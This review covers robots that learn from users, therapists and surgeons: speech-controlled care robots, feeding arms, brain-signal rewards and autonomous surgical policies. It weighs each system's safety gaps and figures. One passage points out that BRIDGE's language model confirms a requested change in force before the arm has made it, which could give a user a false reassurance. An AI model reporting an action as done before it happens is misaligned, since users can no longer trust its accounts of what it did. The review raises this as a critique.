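Speech can replace a joystick for people who have a clear voice but weak hands. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system called BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community. A mobile robot scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce from a spoon, and wiped their forearm with a dry washcloth, a task the team called bathing. While the arm moved, participants could tell it to go elsewhere, change its speed or press more or less firmly.

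A large language model turns each remark into numbers. A simple request such as "go slower" halves the speed, and no single request can change speed or force by more than a factor of three. If a user asks for more speed or force near a part of the body, the effect fades with distance, *d*, from that part:

multiplier = 1 + (*k* − 1) × exp(−*d*² ÷ (2 × (7 cm)²))

If the user asks the robot to go twice as fast near the wrist, *k* is 2. The speed doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at 7 cm from it, and rises by 14% at 14 cm.

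The arm never moves faster than 10 cm per second, no matter how many requests the user makes. It also pauses while the software interprets a remark. Interpreting a remark and planning the new movement took 1.7 seconds on average. If the meaning is unclear, the robot leaves its planned movement unchanged and asks a question. It did this for 17% of remarks, and all participants agreed that the questions were useful.

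These measures leave some gaps. The pause starts only after the user has finished speaking, so at top speed the arm could travel 30 cm during a three-second sentence. If the user says "This doesn't feel good," the robot asks a question instead of pulling back, so a user in pain would need a separate stop command that works immediately. Wang and colleagues describe a fixed cap on speed but not on force. Successive requests compound, so three that each tripled the force would raise the target to 27 times its original value unless another part of the robot limited it.

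Each participant tried every task with the full system, with a version that obeyed without replying, and with a version that paused after each remark but ignored it. With the first two versions, participants brought the scratcher to a marked spot and sped the spoon up to three to four times its deliberately slow starting speed. Participants were more confident that the robot had understood them when it replied aloud, but they did not feel significantly more successful or more in control.

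The bathing task was more worrying because participants gave high success ratings to the version that ignored them, and these ratings did not differ significantly from the full system's. Some said they had felt the force change when it had not. A user with fragile skin who asked for a lighter touch could likewise believe the robot had complied and not ask again. If the robot were also learning preferences, it would record the user as satisfied with the original force.

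BRIDGE's spoken confirmation only partly solves this problem. The language model writes both the confirmation and the instruction to the arm before the arm has carried it out. If the arm then failed to reduce the force, the user would have heard a false reassurance. A confirmation based on the measured force would be safer.

### Remarks after watching the robot

A user can also give feedback before the robot comes near. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), researchers at the University of Pittsburgh showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. The participants said or typed what they thought. Software used their remarks to decide how fast the robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing.

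The software works in four steps:

1. A language model sorts the remark and the user's background into categories that occupational therapists use. For example, it files "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe" under values and beliefs, because the remark expresses a need to feel safe.
2. The model writes a default, any exceptions and a reason for each. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay farther away when approaching from the side, because the user is uncomfortable with it there.
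3. It turns these rules into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a setting. "Is the robot approaching the user's side?" leads to a large distance if the answer is yes and a medium one if it is no.
4. The software repeats the whole process ten times, and a language model from a different company scores the resulting trees and picks the best set.

The scoring model, which the team calls the judge, checks only the form of the rules. Each question must be about one thing the robot can observe, "yes" and "no" must have separate branches, and every path must end in a permitted setting. Its instructions are to ignore clinical logic, so a tree that sped the robot up near someone who had asked it to slow down could get full marks. The team damaged trees to create 360 test cases, which the judge scored with 97% accuracy, but this shows only that it can spot faulty form.

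People had to check whether the rules made sense. Two experts traced all 42 of the model's conclusions about the participants' preferences into the trees and found no errors. By the formula for clean runs, this supports an error rate below about 7% for the step from rules to trees. It does not show whether the model's conclusions about the participants were correct.

Three occupational therapists reviewed the model's reasoning and the final rules for all ten participants. They judged that the rules reflected what participants had said and posed no physical or practical risk. They criticised some of the clinical labels, such as calling a feature of the robot's hardware an "environmental factor". They also noted that the software did not anticipate needs from a diagnosis alone and would not make fewer announcements as a user grew used to the robot. Shankar and colleagues report 90% agreement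 on the safety check, which means that all three therapists' ratings fell within one point of each other 90% of the time, not that 90% of the rules were safe.

The team never ran the rules on a robot. They cite research showing that people give similar opinions on simple tasks whether they see a robot on video or in person. That may not hold when an arm comes close to someone's face, and the study deliberately excluded feeding and handing objects over.

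Giving free remarks took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds and required less effort than comparing every pair of settings. The full comparison needed 153 judgements, and participants made an average of 41 before the 30-minute limit. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. However, few designers would ask a tired user to compare every pair. The preference software for hip exoskeletons described earlier learnt useful settings from 20 comparisons per run, although it had fewer situations to cover.

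An ordinary questionnaire took only 4 minutes 10 seconds. Participants found it somewhat more demanding mentally and physically than speaking freely. However, it lets users choose a setting directly, so no software can misinterpret them. The main advantage of free remarks is that users can raise something the designers did not think to ask about. A robot could start with the questionnaire, then invite remarks and read any resulting change back to the user for approval.

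### Chewing, talking and facial expressions

WAFFLE, the bite-timing system built by Padmanabha and colleagues, does not need commands from the user. The team compared its decisions to move or stop with those of the participants who had driven the arm themselves. The decisions matched 67% of the time when the software used the same threshold for everyone, and 70% when it used the best threshold for each person. An arm that never stopped would have matched the participants' decisions 40% of the time.

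People's choices also varied, which limits how high such a score can go. The same person might bring the fork closer while still chewing one mouthful but wait until they had finished the next. The score counts a needless pause and an unwanted advance as equally bad, although only the advance brings a fork towards someone who is still eating.

The 15 non-disabled people who tested WAFFLE liked it despite these errors. When they ate alone, 13 said that its bites came at the right time on average. Nine said this of an arm triggered by an open mouth, and none said it of an arm that fed them every 45 seconds. When they ate in company, eight said it of WAFFLE and eight said it of the fixed timer.

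In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) examined users' comments on WAFFLE and CRAFTT, another feeding system. CRAFTT uses a camera to detect small facial expressions, head movements and changes in gaze, which it treats as signs of comfort or stress. It then adjusts the arm's approach speed and stopping distance from the mouth. Gupta and colleagues call this implicit control, in which the robot acts by itself but adapts to behaviour that the user does not intend as a command.

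Most of the relevant comments, 11 of 15 for WAFFLE and 13 of 15 for CRAFTT, linked a feeling of control to the robot seeming to respond to the user. Some users liked CRAFTT because it moved faster or came closer, and others because it slowed down or stopped farther away.

A few people preferred to give a deliberate signal. One WAFFLE participant liked the open-mouth trigger because it "relied on an explicit cue". Another had to think of something to do to delay the arm. Some felt they had to sit unnaturally still, since head movements could stop the arm. One found that the system sometimes missed their chewing. Gupta and colleagues note that such errors make users watch the robot more closely, which brings back some of the effort the system was meant to remove.

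Users can feel in control of a robot without being able to stop it. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions," but the software infers stress from the user's face and adjusts the robot's speed and distance. Someone whose face moves little, perhaps because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease, might not get even that response. The bathing task with BRIDGE also showed that people can believe they have influenced a robot that is not responding to them. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining implicit control with an explicit safety override.

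Only two of the 43 participants in these studies had impairments, and a single researcher coded the comments on each system. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people who would otherwise depend on a carer may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot. If so, satisfaction scores from disabled users could hide more errors than scores from non-disabled users.

### Brain responses to errors

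When a person notices a mistake, the brain often produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it, so in principle someone who cannot speak or move could correct a robot just by noticing its error. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes a 2015 project that used these responses as rewards to teach first a simulated arm and then a real one. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) explains that the signals are noisy and that researchers need to reduce how much feedback a person must give.

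In *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020) tested software that detects the brain's response to errors. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight non-disabled people of similar ages steered a robot arm towards a target by moving one hand across a table. In 30% of trials, the researchers cut off the participant's control and made the arm stop and rise by 5 cm. If the software detected an error response, it lowered the arm and gave control back. Otherwise the arm stayed still until the trial ended.

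To spare participants a long calibration, the team trained the software on 15 other people, all non-disabled, and adjusted only its detection threshold for each participant. It performed better than chance for 11 of the 16 participants. Four of the eight people with spinal cord injuries had no clear error response. These figures imply that the method worked for the other four and for seven of the eight non-disabled participants. The study excluded people with major spasms or on ventilators because these could interfere with the recordings, although some of them might benefit most from such a system.

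The method is useful only if it produces few false alarms, which occur when the software detects an error response but the robot has made no error. Lopes-Dias and colleagues counted false alarms when they evaluated the software but did not let these affect the arm. This kept the experiment running smoothly and gave every participant the same number of errors. However, participants never experienced the effect a false alarm would have in real use.

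Suppose the software detects 70% of errors and raises a false alarm in 10% of correct trials. If the robot makes an error in 30 of 100 trials, as in this experiment, there will be 21 correct alarms and 7 false ones, so three in four alarms will be correct. If a better robot makes an error in only 2 of 100 trials, there will be about 1.4 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so only one in eight will be correct. As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms it learns from will be false unless the false-alarm rate also falls.

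Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used such signals to train a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles. They took brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier study. From each recording, the software estimates *p*, the probability that the person has noticed an error, and adds this amount to the arm's reward:

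extra reward = α × (0.5 − *p*)

The designers choose α, which sets how much the brain signals count. With α at 0.3, the arm loses 0.12 points for a strong error response with a *p* of 0.9. If the software gives a *p* of 0.2 because a person's brain produces no clear response, the arm gains 0.09 points, even if it has just made a mistake. A user with no detectable error response could therefore reward every mistake the arm makes.

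Kim and colleagues conclude that giving brain signals a small or moderate weight reduced collisions, but their own results do not consistently support this:

| Weight of brain signals (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The arm had more collisions at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than with no brain signals. At 0.3 it had slightly fewer, but the number of collisions varied too much for such a small difference to mean much. The arm had the fewest collisions at 0.5, where it also failed most often. Kim and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Nobody was watching the simulated arm, so the experiment could not show how a person would react to its mistakes as it learnt.

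### Who took part and what researchers measured

| Study | Feedback | Participants | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Joystick corrections | 20; disability not reported | Time, ratings |
| Liu and colleagues | Joystick commands | 20 in simulation, 15 with an arm; disability not reported | Understanding, effort, time, ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | Speech during movement | 18 older adults | Position, speed, ratings |
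| Shankar and colleagues | Remarks on videos | 10 with paralysis | Time, workload, ratings |
| Padmanabha and colleagues | Chewing, speech, head movement | 15 non-disabled, 2 with motor impairments | Timing, workload, ratings |
| Gupta and colleagues | Bodily signals, including facial expressions | 41 non-disabled, 2 with motor impairments | Comments |
| Lopes-Dias and colleagues | Brain signals | 8 non-disabled, 8 with spinal cord injuries | Error detection |
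| Kim and colleagues | Recorded brain signals | Recordings from 12 people | Success, path efficiency, collisions |

Only 20 people known to have a motor impairment took part in tests of these systems, counting WAFFLE's participants once because Gupta and colleagues reused their comments. Ten of the 20 watched videos, eight steered a robot arm by hand and two were fed by one.

Only the bite-timing and error-detection studies allow a comparison between disabled and non-disabled people. WAFFLE, the bite-timing system, appeared to work about as well for its two users with motor impairments as for the others, and both of these users called its timing appropriate. But each took only 12 bites in the evaluation, and one found the bites slightly early when eating with others. The error-detection software, which uses brain signals, worked for a smaller share of disabled participants than of non-disabled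 ones. Researchers had trained both systems on non-disabled people, so good results in one disabled group do not show that training on non-disabled people will suit another.

Of these eight papers, only the one by Kim and colleagues has collisions among its main measures, and its arm was simulated. None of the others made injuries or near misses a main outcome. The occupational therapists in Pittsburgh considered physical risk, but only when judging rules on paper. Some participants in the WAFFLE study reported early bites, but a rating of average timing cannot show whether any were dangerous.

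The researchers could have measured near misses with little extra equipment. Tao and colleagues could have counted how often the arm touched the shelf, and Wang and colleagues could have recorded how far the arm travelled between a user's first word and the pause. WAFFLE's sensors already detect chewing, so its software could total the time the fork advanced while the user was chewing. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so even a small study can measure them. If the arm touched the shelf in one trial in five, for example, the 40 cereal trials with ILSA would have produced about eight contacts, enough to show whether learning made them rarer.

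## Robots taught by therapists and surgeons

A robot that learns from a therapist or surgeon has a skilled teacher, but its mistakes hurt the patient, not the teacher. Such robots mostly use imitation learning, in which software learns to reproduce a person's recorded demonstrations. Each recording pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the person's next movement, and the software trains a policy to predict that movement from the readings.

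### How small errors grow

Experts rarely make errors, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to correct them. After a small error, the robot's instrument is in a position the expert's never reached, where the software has little to imitate and is more likely to make another error.

Suppose a task takes 100 small movements, and the robot gets 1% of them wrong while its situation resembles the demonstrations. In the worst case, every movement after the first error is also wrong, and the robot makes an average of 37 wrong movements. In a task of 200 movements, it averages 114, so doubling the length of the task triples the number of errors. If the robot could recover, so that each error spoiled only three movements, it would average about 3 wrong movements in the shorter task and 6 in the longer one.

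A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, supplies the missing examples:

1. The software trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The robot runs this policy and reaches the situations that its own errors lead to.
3. The expert shows or states the right action for those situations.
4. The software adds these corrections to the earlier data, retrains the policy on everything and returns to step 2.

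In step 2 the robot has to make mistakes to learn from them, which is unacceptable on a patient. Developers can let the robot make these mistakes in a simulator or on dead tissue. Alternatively, a person can put the robot into a bad position on purpose and record how to get out of it. This is more controlled, but people may not think of the mistakes the robot will really make.

### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

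*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used both staged mistakes and DAgger. The system, developed mainly at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, controls a da Vinci surgical robot during one stage of gallbladder removal. It closes the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, using three clips on each, and then cuts both. The stage has 17 tasks, such as placing the first clip or drawing back to collect another.

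SRT-H has two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest camera images and outputs an instruction in words, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research. The instruction is either the next task or a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The low-level policy turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

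*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training data recorded on 34 pig gallbladders still attached to their livers. The data include about 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, in which the instruments started from a bad position. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, rather than surgeons, gave the demonstrations, and one of them gave 94%. To reuse each organ, they used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors short of cutting until the last repetition. The recordings therefore contain at most 68 real cuts, two for each organ. For the other cuts, software altered the data to make the scissors appear to close.

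The team then applied DAgger to the high-level policy, improving its instructions with corrections collected while the robot was running. People can also correct the robot aloud during use. The Robot Report gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left" and says the robot learns from such corrections.

The team tested four reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered: one without corrective instructions, one without cameras on the robot's wrists, one without DAgger training, and one with a single policy instead of two. They compared the versions' success, speed and ability to recover from errors, and concluded that having two levels improved recovery.

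The full system completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders it had not trained on. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, but nobody corrected the robot. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was necessary 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because another instruction followed three seconds later. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once until the high-level policy redirects it to one, but a later instruction cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube.

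Eight successful operations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the formula for clean runs. Counting the 136 tasks separately gives an upper limit of about 2.2% per task, which is equivalent, because each operation has 17 tasks and a robot that fails 2.2% of them will fail in 31% of operations. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so a 1% failure rate across all those operations would mean more than 7,500 failures a year.

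### What dead tissue leaves out

These figures apply only to organs like the ones in the test. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs they obtained for the training data because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. People also exposed the two tubes by dissection, so the robot never had to find them. During the recordings, a third robot arm held the gallbladder almost vertical, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out.

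*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* lists bleeding, movement from breathing and blocked views among the problems that a living body would add. The researchers poured red dye over an organ to imitate blood, and the robot still worked well, although its training had included nothing similar. But the dye didn't keep flowing, as blood does from a cut vessel. The artery also had no blood pressure, so a clip that failed to seal it could have looked as if it had worked.

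### An appendectomy in living rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul tested a learnt surgical policy on live rabbits. They attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held surgical instruments to record how the surgeon moved them while removing rabbits' appendixes. The final policy learnt from 849 recordings made on four live rabbits, a little over two hours in total. It then controlled two robot arms, and the electric current that cuts the tissue, in operations on four other rabbits.

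The robot collected none of the demonstrations, so they never started from its own mistakes. This made it especially important to test how the policy behaved after a small error. Using earlier recordings from dead rabbits, the team trained 31 versions of the policy and ran each 16 times in a simulator. A run counted as a violation if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 1 cm from the point where it entered the body.

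Developers often choose the policy that most accurately predicts the expert's movements in recordings, but doing so here would have been dangerous. As the team retrained more of the network that interprets the images, the policy's average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs with a violation rose from 6% to 69%. A prediction test covers only situations that the surgeon reached, so it can miss what happens after the robot's own errors.

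The surgeon still had a lot to decide during the live operations. In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked that they were in a suitable starting position and handed over control. The policy then needed the surgeon to indicate, by pressing a key, which of four phases the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the place to cut, or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

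The result depended on the surgeon's keypresses, which gave the policy the phase. The team had built software to recognise the phase from the camera images, but in the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In the simulator, the policy grasped the tissue at the cutting site without a violation in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when the phase came from recognition software trained on the demonstration videos.

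The policy completed three of the four operations in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm at the handover, before the policy had moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Counting the failed handover as a failure of the whole system raises that upper bound to 75%.

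### Following the surgeon's thread

Robots could also take over some of an assistant's work while the surgeon operates. During a long row of stitches, for example, an assistant repeatedly grasps the loose thread and pulls it aside to keep it taut and untangled. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a low-cost arm with two webcams to do this. One person gave all 160 demonstrations in less than an hour, using a silicone pad in place of skin.

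The team compared four kinds of policy, giving each 20 attempts to grasp a thread that a person held still. Success rates ranged from 50% to 75%. With so few attempts, the best policy's true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, so the ranking is uncertain.

Most failures were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. Adding demonstrations made the robot less likely to wander off or repeat useless movements, but even with all 160, depth errors caused 20% to 35% of attempts to fail. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the cameras can detect. Expert corrections would probably not help much either, because showing the robot where the thread is would not make it more visible to a webcam.

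In a trial in which a surgeon stitched alongside the robot, the best policy completed 92% of stitches, an average of one or two failures in every 20. The surgeon's presence may have made the task easier, because a surgeon can hold the thread where the robot will find it. A missed thread usually delays the surgeon by only a few seconds, so a robot in this role can be useful even with a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a robot that cuts.

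### Robots that learn from therapists

A therapist who moves a stroke patient's arm constantly adjusts how firmly to guide it. Hu's thesis on learning from demonstrations describes a robot that learnt from an occupational therapist how much force to apply. The therapist and six stroke survivors provided demonstrations and then tried the robot, and these trials produced preliminary ideas for improving it.

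Johannes Lachner and Noah Geiger are developing a more general system. MIT News' *Personalized physical therapy* describes therapists in Munich who wear force-sensing gloves while cameras record them treating patients. The team plans to train a separate model on each therapist's way of handling patients, then test the models in a long clinical study. So far, it has tested a prototype on healthy people.

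The paper behind the news is *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, by Geiger, Asfour and colleagues. Its model learned from sessions in which an operator wore a headset, not the gloves. The headset tracked the operator's hand, and the robot copied the hand's movements while guiding the arms of eight healthy adults, who relaxed, cooperated with the robot or alternated between the two. The operator's hand moved freely in the air, so the operator could not feel how the other person's arm resisted. A therapist in gloves can feel this, which may make the Munich recordings much more informative.

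The robot behaves as if a spring connected its hand to a point moving along a planned path. The spring's stiffness is its force per metre of stretch. At the starting stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, a patient whose arm lags 5 cm behind the path feels a pull of 40 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kg. A stiff spring guides a weak arm firmly, but it may also pull against a patient who resists because of pain.

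To decide when to soften the spring, the team used a diffusion model, a kind of generative AI that learns to remove noise from data. Here the "noise" is the gap between where the robot's hand is and where the operator would have aimed it, given the forces on it. Removing the noise gives an estimate of the operator's intended path. In each direction, the software then sets:

stiffness = 800 − ρ × (2 × force ÷ distance from the estimated path)

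The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is smallest in the direction that matters most to the task. If the robot's hand is 2 cm from the estimated path under a force of 4 newtons, and ρ is 0.5, the stiffness falls from 800 to 600. It can fall to zero but never rise above 800, which is a useful safeguard because the learnt model cannot make the robot stiffer than its designers chose.

However, the proof that the robot remains stable applies only while its stiffness is falling. If the stiffness rises again while the arm is off the path, the spring force pulling the arm back grows, and the spring gains energy. Suppose a spasm pushes the arm 10 cm off the path while the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre. If the stiffness returned to 800 before the arm moved back, the pull would jump from 20 to 80 newtons. Geiger and colleagues suggest adding an existing method that would prevent this gain in energy.

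Their published tests involved obstacles and pegs rather than patients. The robot fitted a star-shaped peg into its hole in all 30 attempts, whereas a robot with a fixed stiffness of 800 failed every time. Therapy would need a different rule for ρ, because a therapy robot should yield mainly along the intended movement, so that patients do as much as they can themselves. *Physics-Informed Diffusion for Physical Therapist-Like Robot Assistance*, by Geiger, Asfour and colleagues, describes trials of a therapy version with healthy participants. A healthy person who relaxes an arm on request does not reproduce spasticity, so the first patients could again put the robot in situations that its demonstrations did not cover.

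### When the teacher feels no pain

Clinicians give better feedback than most users of feeding or walking robots. They know what a good movement looks like, they are not tired or ill, and they can give corrections while the robot works. But they don't feel what the robot does to the patient, and an anaesthetised patient can't tell them.

If the software treats every movement that the surgeon doesn't correct as acceptable, it will learn from the surgeon's oversights too. Suppose a robot pulls too hard on tissue in 100 operations, and the surgeon, who can see the tissue but not feel the pull, notices it in 60. The software then receives 60 corrections and 40 false approvals. Some harm appears only later. If a clip starts to leak two days after surgery, no one will have corrected the movement that placed it badly.

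Patients in therapy are awake, but a robot that learns only from therapists will account for patients' pain only if the therapists react to it. A therapist who sees a patient wince may ease off. Geiger and colleagues' published model uses forces and positions but no camera images, so it could record the lighter touch but not the wince that prompted it. The cameras in Munich may help, but patients would still need a stop signal they control for pain that the therapist overlooks.

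### Whether a clinician can take over in time

Supervision prevents harm only if the clinician notices an error and stops the robot in time. SRT-H worked without intervention, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments during the three completed rabbit operations, so these successes did not test a clinician's ability to take over. Most surgeons also have little chance to practise taking over, since most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

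The faster a robot moves, the less time a surgeon has to stop a mistake. In the rabbit experiments, the arms could move at up to 5 cm per second and took about 0.3 seconds to follow a command. If a surgeon needed one second to notice a wrong movement and react, an instrument at full speed would travel about 6.5 cm before stopping. At 5 mm per second it would travel only 6.5 mm, so slowing down near delicate tissue makes supervision much more useful. Spoken corrections take longer, and scissors can close before the surgeon finishes giving one.

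The cutting current was on for a total of 3 to 4.6 seconds in each completed operation. A surgeon who reacted after one second could have shortened a misplaced burn but not prevented it. Yee and colleagues therefore required several automatic checks before the current could flow, including that the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, although this check cannot confirm that they hold the right tissue.

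It is safer to have the surgeon approve an irreversible step before it begins. The rabbit policy partly worked this way, because the surgeon had to press a key to start the cutting phase. With SRT-H, somebody has to replace the clip applier with scissors before each cut, and a surgeon could use that pause to inspect the clips and confirm which tube comes next, instead of having to catch a mistake within a second.

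Taking over also brings risks. One of the four handovers from the surgeon to the robot failed. On the day of the live operations, the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm from its entry point under the policy, but it exceeded the permitted 5 mm while a person was steering the arms by remote control. A surgeon who takes control suddenly, without knowing what the robot was about to do, might well make larger errors.

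Therapists can have even less time to intervene. If a spasm locks a patient's arm while the robot's planned path moves on at 10 cm per second, a spring with a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre will pull 80 newtons harder after one second. With the 20-newton limit that Geiger and colleagues used in their obstacle test, the robot would stop after a quarter of a second, probably before a therapist could react.

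Therapists can respond faster if they stay in physical contact with the patient. Northwestern University's *New exoskeleton therapy could redefine how stroke survivors relearn to walk* (2026) describes a system in which therapist and patient each wear an exoskeleton. Software links the two machines as if by springs and shock absorbers, so each person's movements affect the other's and the therapist can continuously adjust the support.

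Recordings of a therapist and a patient wearing linked leg exoskeletons could teach a robot to take the therapist's place. *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation* (2025) mentions preliminary results from a model trained on one such pair. With the robot providing the support, the therapist could watch the patient's whole body but would no longer feel a stumble begin. Since an emergency stop in mid-stride could cause a fall, the therapist would need a way to take over the support without interrupting it.

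## Feeding robots used for whole meals outside the laboratory

Someone who eats with a feeding robot has to supervise it while chewing and talking, with a fork close to their own face, whereas a surgeon or therapist supervises a robot that is working on somebody else. Most research on feeding robots tests one part of the job at a time under controlled conditions. Three projects have tested whole meals outside the laboratory, and the two most recent published detailed logs of what went wrong.

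### The PR2 in Henry Evans's home

In 2014, researchers at Georgia Tech began turning the PR2, a general-purpose robot with wheels and two arms, into a feeding assistant. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes the result. The robot held a bowl in one hand and a utensil in the other. Users clicked one button to make it scoop up food, another to wipe the spoon and a third to bring the food to their mouth, so the robot did not need to predict when they wanted a bite.

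During each delivery, software called an execution monitor checked for anything abnormal. It combined signals from a camera, microphones, touch-sensitive skin, a force sensor, and sensors for joint position and motor current. Unlike a force limit, it used the pattern across all these signals, so in principle it could respond to a shout even when the force was normal. But such a monitor needs a definition of a normal delivery, and deliveries to a user who coughs often or has involuntary movements may not fit it.

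Henry Evans, who has been paralysed and unable to speak since a stroke in 2003, used the system to feed himself at home. Nanavati and colleagues, whose own feeding study is described below, count 130 bites that one PR2 user, probably Evans, took over six sessions, and 20 bites each for eight others. Evans had worked with the laboratory since 2010, so the user with the most recorded bites was probably also the one who knew the robot best.

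### A robot that waits for each command

Nanavati and colleagues at the University of Washington built a cheaper system around a single arm, which can stand on a tripod or attach to a wheelchair or hospital table. The arm normally waits for a command before each stage of a bite, whereas WAFFLE estimates when the user is ready.

Users control the arm through a web page on their own phone, tablet or laptop, with whatever assistive device they already use. They tap a piece of food in a live picture of the plate, and the software outlines three possible pieces to choose from. The arm skewers the chosen piece and waits. On the next command, it finds the user's face, moves the fork to the mouth in a straight line and stays there until the user tells it to move away. The user can pause the arm at any time, then retry the movement, go back or steer the arm directly.

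Users who find this tiring can switch on "auto-continue" at three points, so that the arm goes on to the next step by itself when it detects food on the fork, a face at the expected distance, or an empty fork at the mouth.

The team worked out what might go wrong with Tyler Schrenk, a community researcher, meaning a member of the research team who belongs to the group the robot is for. They listed these problems:

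- **The user** no longer wants the bite, gets drawn into conversation, starts coughing, eats only part of the bite or presses the wrong button.
- **The robot** hits an object, fails to find or pick up the food, fails to find the face or stops too far from it.
- **The surroundings** cause trouble when food falls off the fork, the user or plate is in an unexpected position, the network or phone fails, or noise confuses the voice control.

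Schrenk observed that users could recover from many of these problems themselves if they could try again, steer the robot and adjust it. The design therefore relies more on letting users correct mistakes than on predicting what they want.

### Six meals on campus

Schrenk died before the planned trial in his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko took over as community researcher. Ko ate one meal in a campus cafeteria, and five other people each ate one in an office or conference room. All six need help to eat. Five have spinal cord injuries, and the other has arthrogryposis, a condition that stiffens the joints.

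| Person | Food picked up | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Median time per bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 15 of 19 attempts (79%) | 8 | 1 | 2 min 26 s |
| Second participant | 24 of 37 (65%) | 2 | 10 | 1 min 10 s |
| Third participant | 31 of 45 (69%) | 7 | 7 | 1 min 0 s |
| Fourth participant | 30 of 34 (88%) | 22 | 3 | 1 min 10 s |
| Fifth participant | 23 of 29 (79%) | 5 | 1 | 1 min 15 s |
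| Ko | 14 of 18 (78%) | 3 | 2 | 1 min 41 s |

Overall, the arm picked up food in 75% of attempts, slightly below the 80% that the team considered good enough for practical use. The type of food made a large difference. The arm skewered every piece of chicken and potato in the fourth participant's meal, but only 4 of the third participant's 17 strawberries. The software can learn from experience how best to skewer each food, but the team switched off this learning during the campus meals to make the robot more reliable. The arm therefore repeated a movement that did not work on soft strawberries until the participant asked a researcher to change it.

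Users solved 47 of the 71 problems themselves. This total makes the design look better than it was, because the fourth participant solved 22 of them, mostly by closing pop-ups on his phone. In the other five meals, users solved 25 problems and researchers solved 21. Many of the researchers' fixes had to be done by hand, such as straightening the fork in the gripper or lifting a router off the floor, and a user who cannot lift a fork cannot do these things however much control the web page offers.

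Some commands that looked deliberate were accidental. The first participant's phone registered a number he said in conversation as a button press, though this only opened another page. On another bite, he pressed "back" instead of "retry". The arm moved away from his mouth, but auto-continue detected his face and the arm immediately returned. The software had treated a visible face as a request for food, and the team changed this behavior after the meal.

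A more alarming fault occurred during the third participant's meal, when the arm made a very large, unnecessary swing on its way to the plate. A researcher hit the emergency stop, but the press did not register, so a second researcher shut down the control software. The arm made a similar swing during Ko's meal, but he pressed the stop himself and it worked. The team then replaced a worn adapter on the stop button and programmed the arm to reject any plan that involved too much rotation.

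The two swings happened in the first 119 attempts to pick up food, a rate of about 1.7%. None happened in the 63 attempts after the repair, but that result is compatible with a rate as high as 4.6%. The new rule is a better reason for confidence because it blocks large rotations directly.

### Force limits and the watchdog

The arm stops if the force on the fork exceeds a limit that depends on the task. The limit is 1 newton on the way to the face, about 50 newtons while picking up food and 4 newtons at other times. Skewering needs a firm push, so with a single limit low enough for a face, the arm couldn't pick up much of the food. However, the higher limit also applies if a carer reaches for the plate while the arm is picking up food. That force is about the weight of 5 kg, and could hurt the carer if applied through the points of a fork.

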